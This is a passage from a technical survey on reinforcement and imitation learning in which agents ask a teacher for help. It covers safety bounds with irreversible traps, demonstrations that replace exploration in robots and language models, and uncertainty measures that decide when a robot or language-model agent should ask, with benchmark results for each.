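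Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For the river level and a million steps, this gives about 32,000 random questions and ε = 0.001. If L = σ = 1, the constants in the proof give at most 29 mistakes for a learner that sees every answer, and about 930 for one that sees only the answers to its random questions. At a risk of 0.001 per mistake, the total added risk is at most 0.93, which is almost no guarantee. Over a trillion steps, this bound falls to about 0.05, but the learner asks a billion random questions. The bucket algorithm has a far better bound over a million steps because it asks more often and relies on a more specific assumption about the teacher.

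The algorithm takes any proposed action that passes the check, even if it then queries the teacher at random and learns that the teacher would do something else. A real system would presumably follow the teacher's answer.

### From safety to reward

Safety alone does not guarantee reward, since a delivery cart can stay safe by never leaving the depot. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent in an MDP with traps could earn nearly as much reward as its teacher while its requests for help became rare. They later proved that the same algorithm achieves this. In the later result, regret compares separate runs by the teacher and the agent from the same starting state, so an agent stuck in a low-reward state (Hell) while its teacher is in a high-reward one (Heaven) loses reward at every later step.

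The proof splits this regret into the reward lost directly through bad actions and the reward lost by being in worse states afterwards. Suppose the teacher takes the road and earns 1 a day for 1,000 days. The agent does the same for 400 days, but on day 401 it drives onto a bridge that collapses, and it earns nothing more, so it loses 600. In the states the agent visited, the teacher's actions would have earned 401 in total, because the cart was still working on the morning of day 401. The agent therefore lost 1 through the bad action itself and the other 599 through the worse states that followed.

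The number of wrong actions limits the first part. To bound the second part, the proof uses the fact that the agent never observes μ and so behaves the same whatever μ is. The safety bound therefore holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, and we can choose μ(s, a) to be the probability that action a leads to some set of states, such as those in which the cart still works. If R bounds the total regret for every such choice, the agent's chance of being in the set at any step is at most R below the teacher's. Since this holds for every set of states, being in different states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most R per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With R = 0.01, the loss is at most 10 over 1,000 days.

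This argument needs local generalization for the transitions. If the agent uses the teacher's action from s′ in s, the variation distance between the resulting distribution over next states and the one under the teacher's own action must be at most L‖s − s′‖. The rewards themselves need not satisfy any such condition. Under either of the two conditions on the policy class, the final theorem then gives:

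- an expected loss of reward of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)
- an expected number of questions of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, Dⁿ stands for the average of the nth power of the largest distance between any two states the agent meets, and the 1/σ terms disappear under the Littlestone condition. The exponent is below 1, so both the loss per step and the rate of asking approach zero. The bounds are for two actions, but the agent can handle more by running a copy of the learner for each action. The teacher doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent learns only from the teacher's answers and never uses rewards, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it cannot discover that another policy is better.

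In an MDP, smoothness restricts the environment. If a crashed cart stays where it is permanently, its next state is certain, so the baseline distribution must give that state a probability of at least σ. At most 1/σ states can have that much probability, or ten if σ = 0.1. A programmer could avoid this limit by representing all wrecks as the same state.

Plaut and colleagues published this result in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. To their knowledge, it is the first guarantee of its kind for problems with both an infinite state space and mistakes the agent cannot undo.

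### A million steps in one, two and ten dimensions

The number of questions depends heavily on n. The table gives the leading term T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and other factors. It also shows how much longer the run must be for the rate of asking to halve.

| Dimension n | Questions in a million steps | Increase in T that halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
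| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks for help at more than half of all steps. If each state were an image described by 1,000 numbers, the leading term would be about 993,000, so the agent would almost always ask for help.

This happens because nearby answers become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. Points spaced 0.1 apart number about 10 along a line of length 1, 100 in a square and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube. The other factors raise the bound further. If each of ten coordinates ranges from 0 to 1, D can be as large as √10, which makes Dⁿ equal to 100,000. The bound is then far above a million, so it doesn't rule out a question at every step.

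The 2024 version had a weaker exponent, (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives leading terms of 100,000, 251,000 and 720,000 for the same three dimensions. The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) also arises in problems without traps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained it in a regret bound for infinite-state problems in which the agent can recover from any mistake.

These are all upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer requests. A better description of the state would also help, because n is the dimension of the description that satisfies local generalization, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels. The agent doesn't have to compute that description, but the distances it uses must reflect it, and someone must know n to set k and ε. Plaut and colleagues also expect that data recorded before the agent starts could improve the bounds significantly, because the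 agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with requests. If so, demonstrations given beforehand would reduce the number of later requests.

### Rare questions and a fixed cap

A KWIK learner's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because its number of ⊥ answers has a fixed cap and the teacher can eventually finish helping. For the gate on the bridge, the cap was 185, however long the cart runs. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that questions become rarer, so the teacher has to remain available. In one dimension, the leading term rises from 32,000 questions in a million steps to a billion in a trillion steps, while the rate falls from 3.2% to 0.1%.

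Part of this difference comes from the accuracy that each guarantee requires. The cap of 185 allows every prediction to be wrong by 0.1, forever. If the cart's total error over T steps had to approach zero, the permitted error per prediction would have to fall below 1/T, and the KWIK cap would grow at least as fast as T². If Plaut and colleagues instead kept ε fixed, the distance check would eventually run out of new places that trigger a request, except where the learner kept proposing the wrong action, but the bound on total risk would no longer approach zero.

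The assumptions also differ. The KWIK bound for linear dynamics, of order n³/ε⁴, is polynomial in the dimension because data from one region help predict what happens everywhere. Under local generalization, an answer helps only in nearby states, so the agent has to ask in every region it visits. But a KWIK learner is never allowed to make an inaccurate prediction, which is why it does badly on long conjunctions. Plaut and colleagues' agent can make hundreds of wrong choices as long as each is nearly as safe as the teacher's, so it can use learners that KWIK would exclude.

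### What the algorithm takes for granted

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it requires. The default learner's list can contain up to (41T)^d policies, which for a million steps is 41 million if d = 1 and about 10³⁸ if d = 5. They suggest that existing techniques might avoid the need to list the policies. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and knows a class that contains the teacher's policy. The slides list applications to reinforcement learning and language models as future work, along with learning without a teacher. An agent without a teacher might learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, but the present model does not include such experiences.

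The safety guarantee depends most directly on the distances. Suppose the cart measures a distance of 0.0005 to a stored crossing, but the true distance is 0.5 in a description that satisfies local generalization. The cart crosses without asking for help, and the bound on the added risk of that one action is 0.5L instead of 0.0005L. Plaut and colleagues compare assuming exact distances to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

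## Demonstrations in place of exploration for neural-network agents

The agents in the earlier proofs count visits, list hypotheses or measure distances. A neural network can represent policies for images or text, but each update can change its predictions everywhere, and it keeps no record of what it hasn't tried. This makes optimistic exploration difficult and a teacher more attractive. But Abbeel and Ng's proofs no longer apply either, so whether demonstrations can still replace exploration has to be tested mostly by experiment. The most informative tasks have sparse rewards, where the agent gets no reward until it has done almost everything right.

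### Atari games and stacked blocks

Hester and colleagues, in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), trained a network on a teacher's recorded play before the network played on its own. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the method, DQfD, combines two main objectives. The first trains the network to rank the teacher's action above the alternatives, and the second keeps its value estimates consistent from one step to the next. Once the agent starts playing, it trains on a mixture of the teacher's data and its own. On Atari video games, it started better, learned faster and earned more reward on average than DQN, a standard agent without demonstrations.

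Nair and colleagues, in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), taught a simulated robot to stack six blocks using reinforcement learning and 100 demonstrations. They rejected more than half of their recordings because the tower fell when they released a block, and the ones they kept still included some dropped blocks. The demonstrations made exploration easier, but they were not the only way to solve the problem. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) reported solving a similar set of tasks without any demonstrations.

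### Handing over earlier and earlier

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a teacher, called the guide policy, that can act for part of an episode. The guide can be any program that does the task better than chance, such as a network trained to imitate demonstrations. At first, the guide controls nearly the whole episode and the agent takes only the last few steps. Whenever the two together perform well enough, the agent takes over a little earlier, until it acts alone.

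Suppose a task takes 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the agent is rewarded only if all 20 choices are correct. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If a good guide takes the first 19 steps, the agent only has to learn which of the two final actions earns the reward. The guide then takes 18 steps, and the agent tries both actions at step 19 and finishes with the one it has already learned. Repeating this back to the first step lets the agent solve 20 two-action problems instead of searching about a million sequences.

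Uchendu and colleagues prove this for a simplified version in which the agent learns one step at a time, from the last to the first. Their proof covers ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one. With S states, A actions and a horizon of H, its shortfall from the optimal policy after T episodes is at most of order

C × H^(7/3) × (SA)^(1/3) / T^(1/3).

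The number of episodes needed to reach a given shortfall is therefore polynomial in the horizon with the guide, but can be exponential without it. Optimistic methods can also achieve polynomial bounds, but they need a measure of the agent's uncertainty, which is hard to get from a network that takes images as input.

The factor C measures the guide's coverage using the same ratio as Ross and Bagnell's coverage factor, applied to the optimal policy and the guide. Unlike theirs, it ignores actions, so the guide only has to reach the right states. In the 20-step task, a guide that errs 5% of the time at each step still reaches the last state in 38% of episodes, which makes C about 2.7. A guide that acts at random reaches it once in about 524,000 episodes, so C is about 524,000 and the bound is useless. The theorem therefore removes the exponential search only if the guide already reaches the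 states the optimal policy visits reasonably often.

Uchendu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift any object from a table. With 20 demonstrations, a guide trained to imitate them succeeded 19% of the time. QT-Opt, a method that learns the values of actions, never succeeded without the jump-start, even with the same demonstrations in its memory. With the jump-start, it succeeded 91% of the time. With 200 demonstrations, QT-Opt reached 92% with or without the jump-start.

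When the arm had to lift one particular object, the guide trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded in 5% of attempts, compared with 29% for QT-Opt and 54% with the jump-start. With 20,000 demonstrations, the guide reached 48% by imitation alone, compared with 55% with the jump-start. Because the controls also had the demonstrations, these results show that the jump-start makes better use of a few demonstrations, but they don't show how an agent without demonstrations would perform.

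Picking the hand-over point at random in each episode worked almost as well by the end of training, although learning was slower at first. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from starting the agent in useful places, and less from their order. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that with a bad guide, such as one that stands still in a small maze, the agent may learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random.

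### Learning values from recorded and new data

Hy-Q, the agent in *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), needs only recordings, not a teacher who can act. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each round, it adds the results to its data and refits its estimates. Like Ross and Bagnell's method, it uses a substantial share of recorded data throughout.

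Song and colleagues' proof resembles Abbeel and Ng's, but uses the consistency of value estimates instead of the accuracy of a model. An estimate is consistent if it equals, on average, the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are consistent both in the recorded data and along the agent's own route, the agent does at least about as well as any policy the recordings cover. If they are inconsistent along its route, that route must differ substantially from earlier ones, so the agent collects useful new data. They conclude that "no explicit exploration is required".

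The proof shows that the agent's total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. It assumes that the environment has a limited kind of complexity and that the agent's class of functions contains the true values and every target that arises during fitting. Nobody can guarantee that both assumptions hold for an ordinary neural network, so Song and colleagues also ran experiments.

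One experiment with Hy-Q used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are sparse. The teacher was a program that scored about 6,400, and Hy-Q received 100,000 recorded steps. It needed less than a tenth as many steps of its own as Random Network Distillation (RND), an exploration algorithm designed for this game. Hy-Q also did well when half of the recorded steps came from a random policy, whereas DQfD and pure imitation failed.

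Song and colleagues trained the teacher with RND, and their comparison does not count that exploration. Demonstrations do save exploration if a good player is already available, but the experiment does not show that the task can be solved with less exploration overall.

### Robots with and without a demonstration

*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) separates the effect of a demonstration from the effect of practice. The agent stores what it learns about a task in a memory, and then uses this memory to control a robot. Its success rates were:

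| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| With the demonstration | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The demonstration alone raised the success rate by only one point, practice alone lowered it by 11.5 points, and the two together raised it by 10.5 points. Without a demonstration, the agent had no working attempt to start from, and its practice did not reliably lead to a good memory. This fits the theory, in which the teacher's traces and the agent's own trials play different roles. However, while learning, the agent also received a success signal and key points from the robot's path in the demonstration.

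Several studies find that very few demonstrations can be enough. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) trained agents with 1, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations under sparse rewards. A single demonstration was enough to solve the task, and more made learning faster. Successful but clumsy demonstrations also worked, although they slowed learning in one environment and slightly lowered the final score in another.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AutoSERL, a method that starts from a single demonstration and intervenes automatically during training. The interventions became less frequent as the robot learned. After the same training time on real robots, AutoSERL succeeded more often than SERL, an earlier method that started with 20 demonstrations. SERL had no automatic interventions, so the result shows that a method can make up for 19 missing demonstrations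 by other means, not that one demonstration is better than 20.

Comparisons with agents that have no demonstrations are often hard to interpret because the agents also differ in other ways. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a study of industrial assembly, an agent without demonstrations failed to align a connector reliably, even with a reward for moving in the right direction. But it also lacked the ready-made movements and human interventions that the successful agent had. *SimLauncher* (2025) removed one component of its training method at a time on a pick-and-place task. Performance dropped most without the real-world demonstrations, which came from a policy trained in simulation. That policy had a success rate of 73.3%, so a policy that often fails can still produce useful demonstrations.

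### When every attempt at a problem fails

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, typically on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The state is the problem and the text generated so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. In its simplest form, it calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets at least one success in only 0.8% of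 groups of eight.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about four billion parameters, solved fewer than half of the problems in one large training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

They also tested whether the model could solve such problems without a teacher. Rewarding it for more varied token choices made its output increasingly random, and it solved about as few hard problems as with ordinary training. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either, because the model improved on those and stalled on the hard ones. This is evidence against undirected exploration, but it doesn't test optimistic exploration because, unlike R-max's bonus, a bonus for randomness doesn't direct the model to approaches it knows little about.

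### One worked solution among eight attempts

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) replace one of the model's eight attempts with a teacher's solution. For their method, LUFFY, they used about 45,000 problems with solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, after removing solutions that were wrong or very long.

If the model's seven attempts all fail, the average reward, including the teacher's solution, is 1/8. The teacher's solution then has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8, so the model learns mainly from the teacher. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the teacher's solution has no influence. Like Walsh and colleagues' protocol, this method uses the demonstration most where the agent does badly, but nobody has to decide when to give one.

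This simple version learned quickly at first, then levelled off and ended up no better than training without a teacher. The model reinforced the parts of the teacher's solutions that it already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar ones. Its attempts also became less varied much sooner, so it had fewer chances to find anything new. Yan and colleagues therefore changed how strongly each of the teacher's tokens affects training. A token that the model gives a 1% probability counts about eight times as much as before, and one at 50% counts a little over a quarter as much.

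The experiments compared several methods of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks on other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation of the teacher | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
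| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The teacher's solutions added 4.6 points in mathematics and only 0.5 elsewhere, compared with Yan and colleagues' own control. They report larger gains in their abstract, of more than 6.4 and 6.2 points, but these compare LUFFY with earlier models that other groups had trained on different data, so the control is the fairer comparison. The gain in mathematics was uneven, and on one benchmark, Minerva, LUFFY scored 1.8 points below the control.

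The table also shows that imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat the control in mathematics but fell 12.5 points behind it on other subjects. Yan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to superficial, rigid imitation, which also led the model to write excessively long answers.

The clearest evidence for using a teacher comes from training Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, on hard problems. Its average training reward collapsed to zero without a teacher but rose steadily with LUFFY. The main results omit scores for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show whether any student surpassed it.

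### The opening lines of a solution

Human-written solutions are easier to find than long reasoning traces in a model's own style, but models learn poorly by imitating them. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained long enough to fit these solutions closely memorised them and then explored too little. Stopping the training earlier left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

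Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, instead shows the model the opening of a human solution and asks it to continue. This resembles a jump-start, with the human as the guide. For each problem, they try a few evenly spaced cut-off points and keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on each problem both with and without the opening, and learns only from what it writes itself.

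Qu and colleagues applied POPE to problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, POPE solved 10% more of these training problems than standard reinforcement learning. On new competition problems, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% for the original model to as much as 58%, and the success rate with 16 attempts rose from 77% to 83%. Because the original model had no further training, part of the improvement on new problems may come from reinforcement learning in general. They used only correct human solutions, so the model could at best equal its teacher on the training problems.

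Practice with an opening helps the model even when it later has to get through the early steps alone. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model often goes back over the opening while it works, and so learns to succeed from points close to the start. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but did worse without it. This result makes their explanation plausible, and also shows that a model can become good at using help without becoming better at the task.

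Other methods change how the model receives demonstrations or where they come from. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the openings during training so that a chosen share of attempts succeeds, and gradually shortens them to nothing. This is closer to Uchendu and colleagues' gradual hand-over than POPE's fixed openings are. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so that the demonstrations are more like what the model would produce itself.

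*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct solutions found by earlier models or training runs. This requires no human or stronger model, but some earlier run must have solved the problem. As with the RND-trained teacher in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the demonstration saves the results of past exploration so that the next agent doesn't have to repeat it.

### Weaker and stronger students

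If demonstrations mainly replace exploration, they should help less as a model becomes able to solve the problems alone. Yan and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. LUFFY's gain over training without a teacher was 8.0 points for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.6 points for one with 7 billion. But the gain was only 3.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model was weak at these problems.

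One reason may be that a student needs some ability to use help. Qu and colleagues expect openings to work best for models that follow instructions well, because the model has to build on steps it could not have written itself. A very weak student may gain little from an opening, and a very strong one does not need it.

The models in these two studies had at most about eight billion parameters. A much larger model may easily solve a problem that a small model fails 128 times, and LUFFY gives the teacher's solution no weight when all of the student's attempts succeed. The gain for the largest current models therefore depends on whether there are still problems that they fail but a teacher can solve.

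## Detecting unfamiliar situations in practice

The guarantees for agents that ask before acting assume either a learner that is never confidently wrong, such as a KWIK learner, or a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, as in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. A neural network provides neither. It scores every action in any state, including states unlike its training data, and its scores there can be as high as in familiar ones. Distances between raw inputs are also unreliable. In a cart's camera view of a bridge, a passing cloud changes far more pixels than a crack in the bridge does.

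Engineers use proxies for unfamiliarity. The agent computes a number that tends to be high when it is about to go wrong, and asks the teacher when the number passes a threshold.

### Distance and confidence

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009) describes an early example, a simulated car that learns to drive on a busy highway by imitating its teacher. The car requests help when a state is unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state is unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest demonstrated state is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. A state is ambiguous if the classifier that picks the car's actions has low confidence in its choice, usually because the teacher did different things in similar states. Confidence counts as low if it is below the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers on held-out demonstrations.

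The car needs the distance test because a classifier can be confident even where it has no data. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring.

| How the car got its demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
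| Car asked, several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car asked and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

With adjusted thresholds, the car needed the fewest demonstrations, but it stopped asking for them while it was still touching other cars 1.9% of the time, typically because it merged too closely. The car was confident when it made these mistakes, and it eliminated them only when the teacher also corrected it. A correction comes after the mistake, which is harmless in a simulator.

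### Disagreement and predicted failure

A common test with neural networks is to train several of them on different random samples of the demonstrations. Their outputs tend to agree where the demonstrations are enough to determine the action and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs serves as an estimate of how unfamiliar a situation is.

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that a familiar state can also be dangerous. A robot that has threaded a ring over a peg many times may still fail if it is slightly misaligned. They therefore train another network to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, and define risk as one minus this estimate. The robot hands control to the teacher if either novelty or risk is too high. It takes control back only when its own action would be close to the teacher's and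 the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, so that control doesn't switch back and forth repeatedly.

The user sets the thresholds indirectly, by giving a budget. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the level that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. Because there are two thresholds, the robot can ask for help at about twice the budgeted rate. In the peg task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

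After training, Hoque and colleagues gave each robot 20 trials with a teacher on call. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, calls in the teacher when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the teacher's.

| Reason for asking | Requests per successful trial | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 1.35 | 20 |
| Novelty only | 1.39 | 18 |
| Risk only | 0.33 | 12 |
| Predicted difference from the teacher | 4.00 | 17 |

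The robot that used only estimated risk to decide when to ask for help failed eight times, although help was available. This fits Hoque and colleagues' warning that the risk estimate is reliable only near states the network has trained on. SafeDAgger asked for help three times as often as the full method and still failed three times. Each robot had also trained with its own rule for asking, so some of the differences may come from what the robots learned rather than from when they asked.

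### Needless requests and missed failures

Suppose a robot faces 1,000 situations and would fail in 50 of them without help. It computes a risk score for each situation and asks the teacher for help when the score is above a threshold. The numbers in this example are invented, and we assume the teacher's help always prevents the failure.

| Threshold | Requests | Needless requests | Missed failures |
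|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 350 | 302 | 2 |

If each request takes the teacher one minute and each failure takes ten, the totals are 325, 200 and 370 minutes, so the middle threshold is best. If a failure takes 100 minutes, the lowest threshold is best, at 550 minutes. If a failure is a trap, even two missed failures may be too many, and the robot may have to ask every time.

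The teacher's time matters just as much. If each request takes three minutes because the teacher has to stop other work, and each failure again takes ten, the totals become 375, 400 and 1,070 minutes. The highest threshold then gives the lowest total, although the robot fails 30 times.

An agent that knows its probability of failure can decide when to ask for help without such a table. If a request takes one minute and a failure wastes ten, it should ask whenever that probability is above 10%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this idea to a language model that can pass its task to a stronger model. The weaker model updates an estimate of its chance of success during the task, and defers when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides. The paper's regret bound depends on calibration, meaning how well the estimates match actual success rates. A model that estimates its risk at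 2% in situations where it fails 30% of the time would never ask for help there. The paper tests the rule mainly in simulation, and leaves open whether the signals from current language models are calibrated well enough.

### Asking when the teacher's choice is in doubt

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that falls between these practical rules and the strict KWIK standard. The learner has a class of candidate functions, one of which correctly gives the probability that the teacher would recommend each action in each state. The teacher's answers can be noisy, and the learner tries to take the action the teacher recommends most often.

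Suppose the learner estimates that the teacher would recommend the bridge 80% of the time and the road otherwise. The learner considers all candidate functions close enough to its past estimates in the states where it asked. If none of them puts the bridge below 60%, the learner crosses without asking. If one puts it at 40%, the teacher might prefer the road, so the learner asks. The true function is among these candidates with high probability, and when it is, the learner never picks the wrong action without asking. This learner only needs to determine which action the teacher prefers, whereas a KWIK learner would need an accurate estimate of the probability itself.

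The difficult states are those where the teacher recommends the bridge 51% of the time and the road 49%, because even a tiny error could reverse the choice. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the teacher's two most likely answers. Call a state a close call if its margin is at most ε, and let T_ε be the number of close calls in T rounds. For one-step decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most

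T_ε + R × E/ε².

R bounds the total excess error of the method that fits the teacher's answers, and is about the logarithm of the number of candidates. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some candidate fits all the earlier states but is wrong about that one. It is about d for linear functions of d features, but it can be nearly as large as the number of candidates, as it is for a combination lock. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the number of questions must depend on some quantity like E in the worst case.

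With R = 7, E = 10 and ε = 0.2, the second term is 1,750. If there are no close calls, the whole bound is 1,750, whether the learner makes ten thousand decisions or a million. If 1% of a million decisions are close calls, the bound rises by 10,000. Mistakes on close calls matter less, because the learner's choice is at most ε less likely than the best choice to match the teacher's answer.

The result extends to tasks with H steps, but the second term grows by a factor of about H², to 700,000 questions for 20 steps. The bound includes only close calls on the route that the teacher's preferred actions would have followed. This is realistic because a good driver may know exactly what to do on an ordinary trip but not in an emergency that careful driving would have avoided.

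Sekhari and colleagues also show that demonstrations alone can be a poor substitute for asking the teacher questions when the teacher is noisy. In some tasks, the number of demonstrations a learner needs grows exponentially with H if it has nothing else to learn from, even if the teacher has a clear preference everywhere on the right route. For example, a teacher who picks the better of two actions five times in eight gets all 20 steps of a route right only about once in 12,000 attempts. If a single error takes the teacher off the route, the demonstrations almost never include the end of it. A learner that can ask questions can follow the teacher's preferred actions itself and reach the end.

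In the algorithm as stated, the agent acts first and then decides whether to ask the teacher, so it is not protected from traps. The rule for deciding when to ask doesn't use the outcome of the action, so the agent could apply it before acting, but the theorem would not automatically cover that version. The agent also has to search through all the candidates that fit the data, which is impractical for most classes.

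In an experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart, Sekhari and colleagues approximated this search by training a small network to disagree with the learner's current prediction while matching the learner's predictions on past questions. The learner improved more slowly than DAgger, a standard method that asks at every step, but made far fewer requests. The approximation is not guaranteed to find the candidate that disagrees most, so the learner could still be confident in a wrong prediction.

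### Robots that ask

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and produce an action as a series of tokens. The probabilities the model assigns to these tokens provide a ready-made measure of uncertainty. *INSIGHT* (2025) found this measure useful for deciding when the robot should ask for help, particularly when a second model processed the uncertainties as a sequence over time. Training the second model worked most reliably with detailed labels of when the robot had needed help.

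Another approach uses a set of worked examples to choose the threshold. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable probabilities into sets of answers with a known error rate. Their robot arm works as follows:

1. The robot generates ten possible action sequences. A learned model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words.
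2. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each outcome is what the user asked for, and the probability that none of them is.
3. The robot keeps every option above a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of these" remains, it asks the teacher to take over.

To set the threshold, Yuan and colleagues labelled the correct options in 80 example tasks and noted the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option in each. With a target of 85%, the threshold is low enough to keep every correct option in at least 69 of the 80 tasks. The 85% target also holds for new tasks, provided that they come from the same distribution as the examples and the descriptions of outcomes are accurate. This protection is limited because the examples do not represent truly unfamiliar situations.

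Yuan and colleagues compared their rule with one based on disagreement within an ensemble, and with a teacher who watched and stepped in at will. In a task that involved putting a cup in a bin, the teacher was in control for 6% of steps with the new rule, 16% with the ensemble and 10% with the watching teacher. In a block insertion task, the figures were 5%, 26% and 6%. They counted each question asked in words as one step. The ensemble rule can trigger unnecessary requests for help when there are several good ways to do a task, since the ensemble's members may disagree even though all of them would succeed.

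Asking questions also helped the robot succeed. On the cup task, choosing among actions without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear and by 15 points when they were ambiguous. Adding calibration and questions raised the success rate in the ambiguous cases by another 15 points.

A robot can also use experience to learn when help is worth requesting. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 134 simulated runs to predict how well the robot would progress alone and how much a person would help. Twenty people then each supervised a four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions as it explored an outdoor area. In one session the robot never asked for help, in another it asked when it had hardly moved or had covered no new ground for about ten seconds, and in the third it used the learned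 policy.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |

By these averages, about nine requests per session did not help under the fixed rule, compared with about four under the learned policy. These requests were not necessarily needless, since the person may have ignored a useful request or given poor directions. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the robot got into difficulty without asking, so the learned policy may have made fewer requests partly because it missed some failures. The robot explored a larger area under the learned policy, which suggests that any such failures did not outweigh the benefit.

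### Language-model agents that ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures both errors. It gives agents programming and database tasks with necessary information missing, and a tool for asking a person. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, were:

| | Programming | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Questions that addressed a real gap | 26% | 54% |
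| Gaps that the model asked about | 35% | 61% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | 9% | 39% |

On a programming task, the model therefore asked three or four needless questions on average and still missed about two thirds of the gaps. A different threshold could reduce one of these errors but would probably increase the other. To reduce both, the model has to detect gaps more accurately. Other models leaned further towards asking too few or too many questions. GPT 5.3 Codex averaged only 1.0 to 1.5 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 on database tasks.

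*DelegationBench* (2026) compares models' decisions with those of three human annotators in 156 scenarios. A model under-intervenes if it acts where most annotators would not, and over-intervenes if it holds back where most would act. A more structured prompt changed the balance between the two errors but did not improve the models' agreement with the annotators or their calibration. Every model did worse in scenarios where the annotators disagreed with each other. These scenarios are close calls in much the same sense as Sekhari and colleagues'.

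### What a request costs the teacher

A count of requests leaves out the time each one takes. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the teacher as

C × (L + I),

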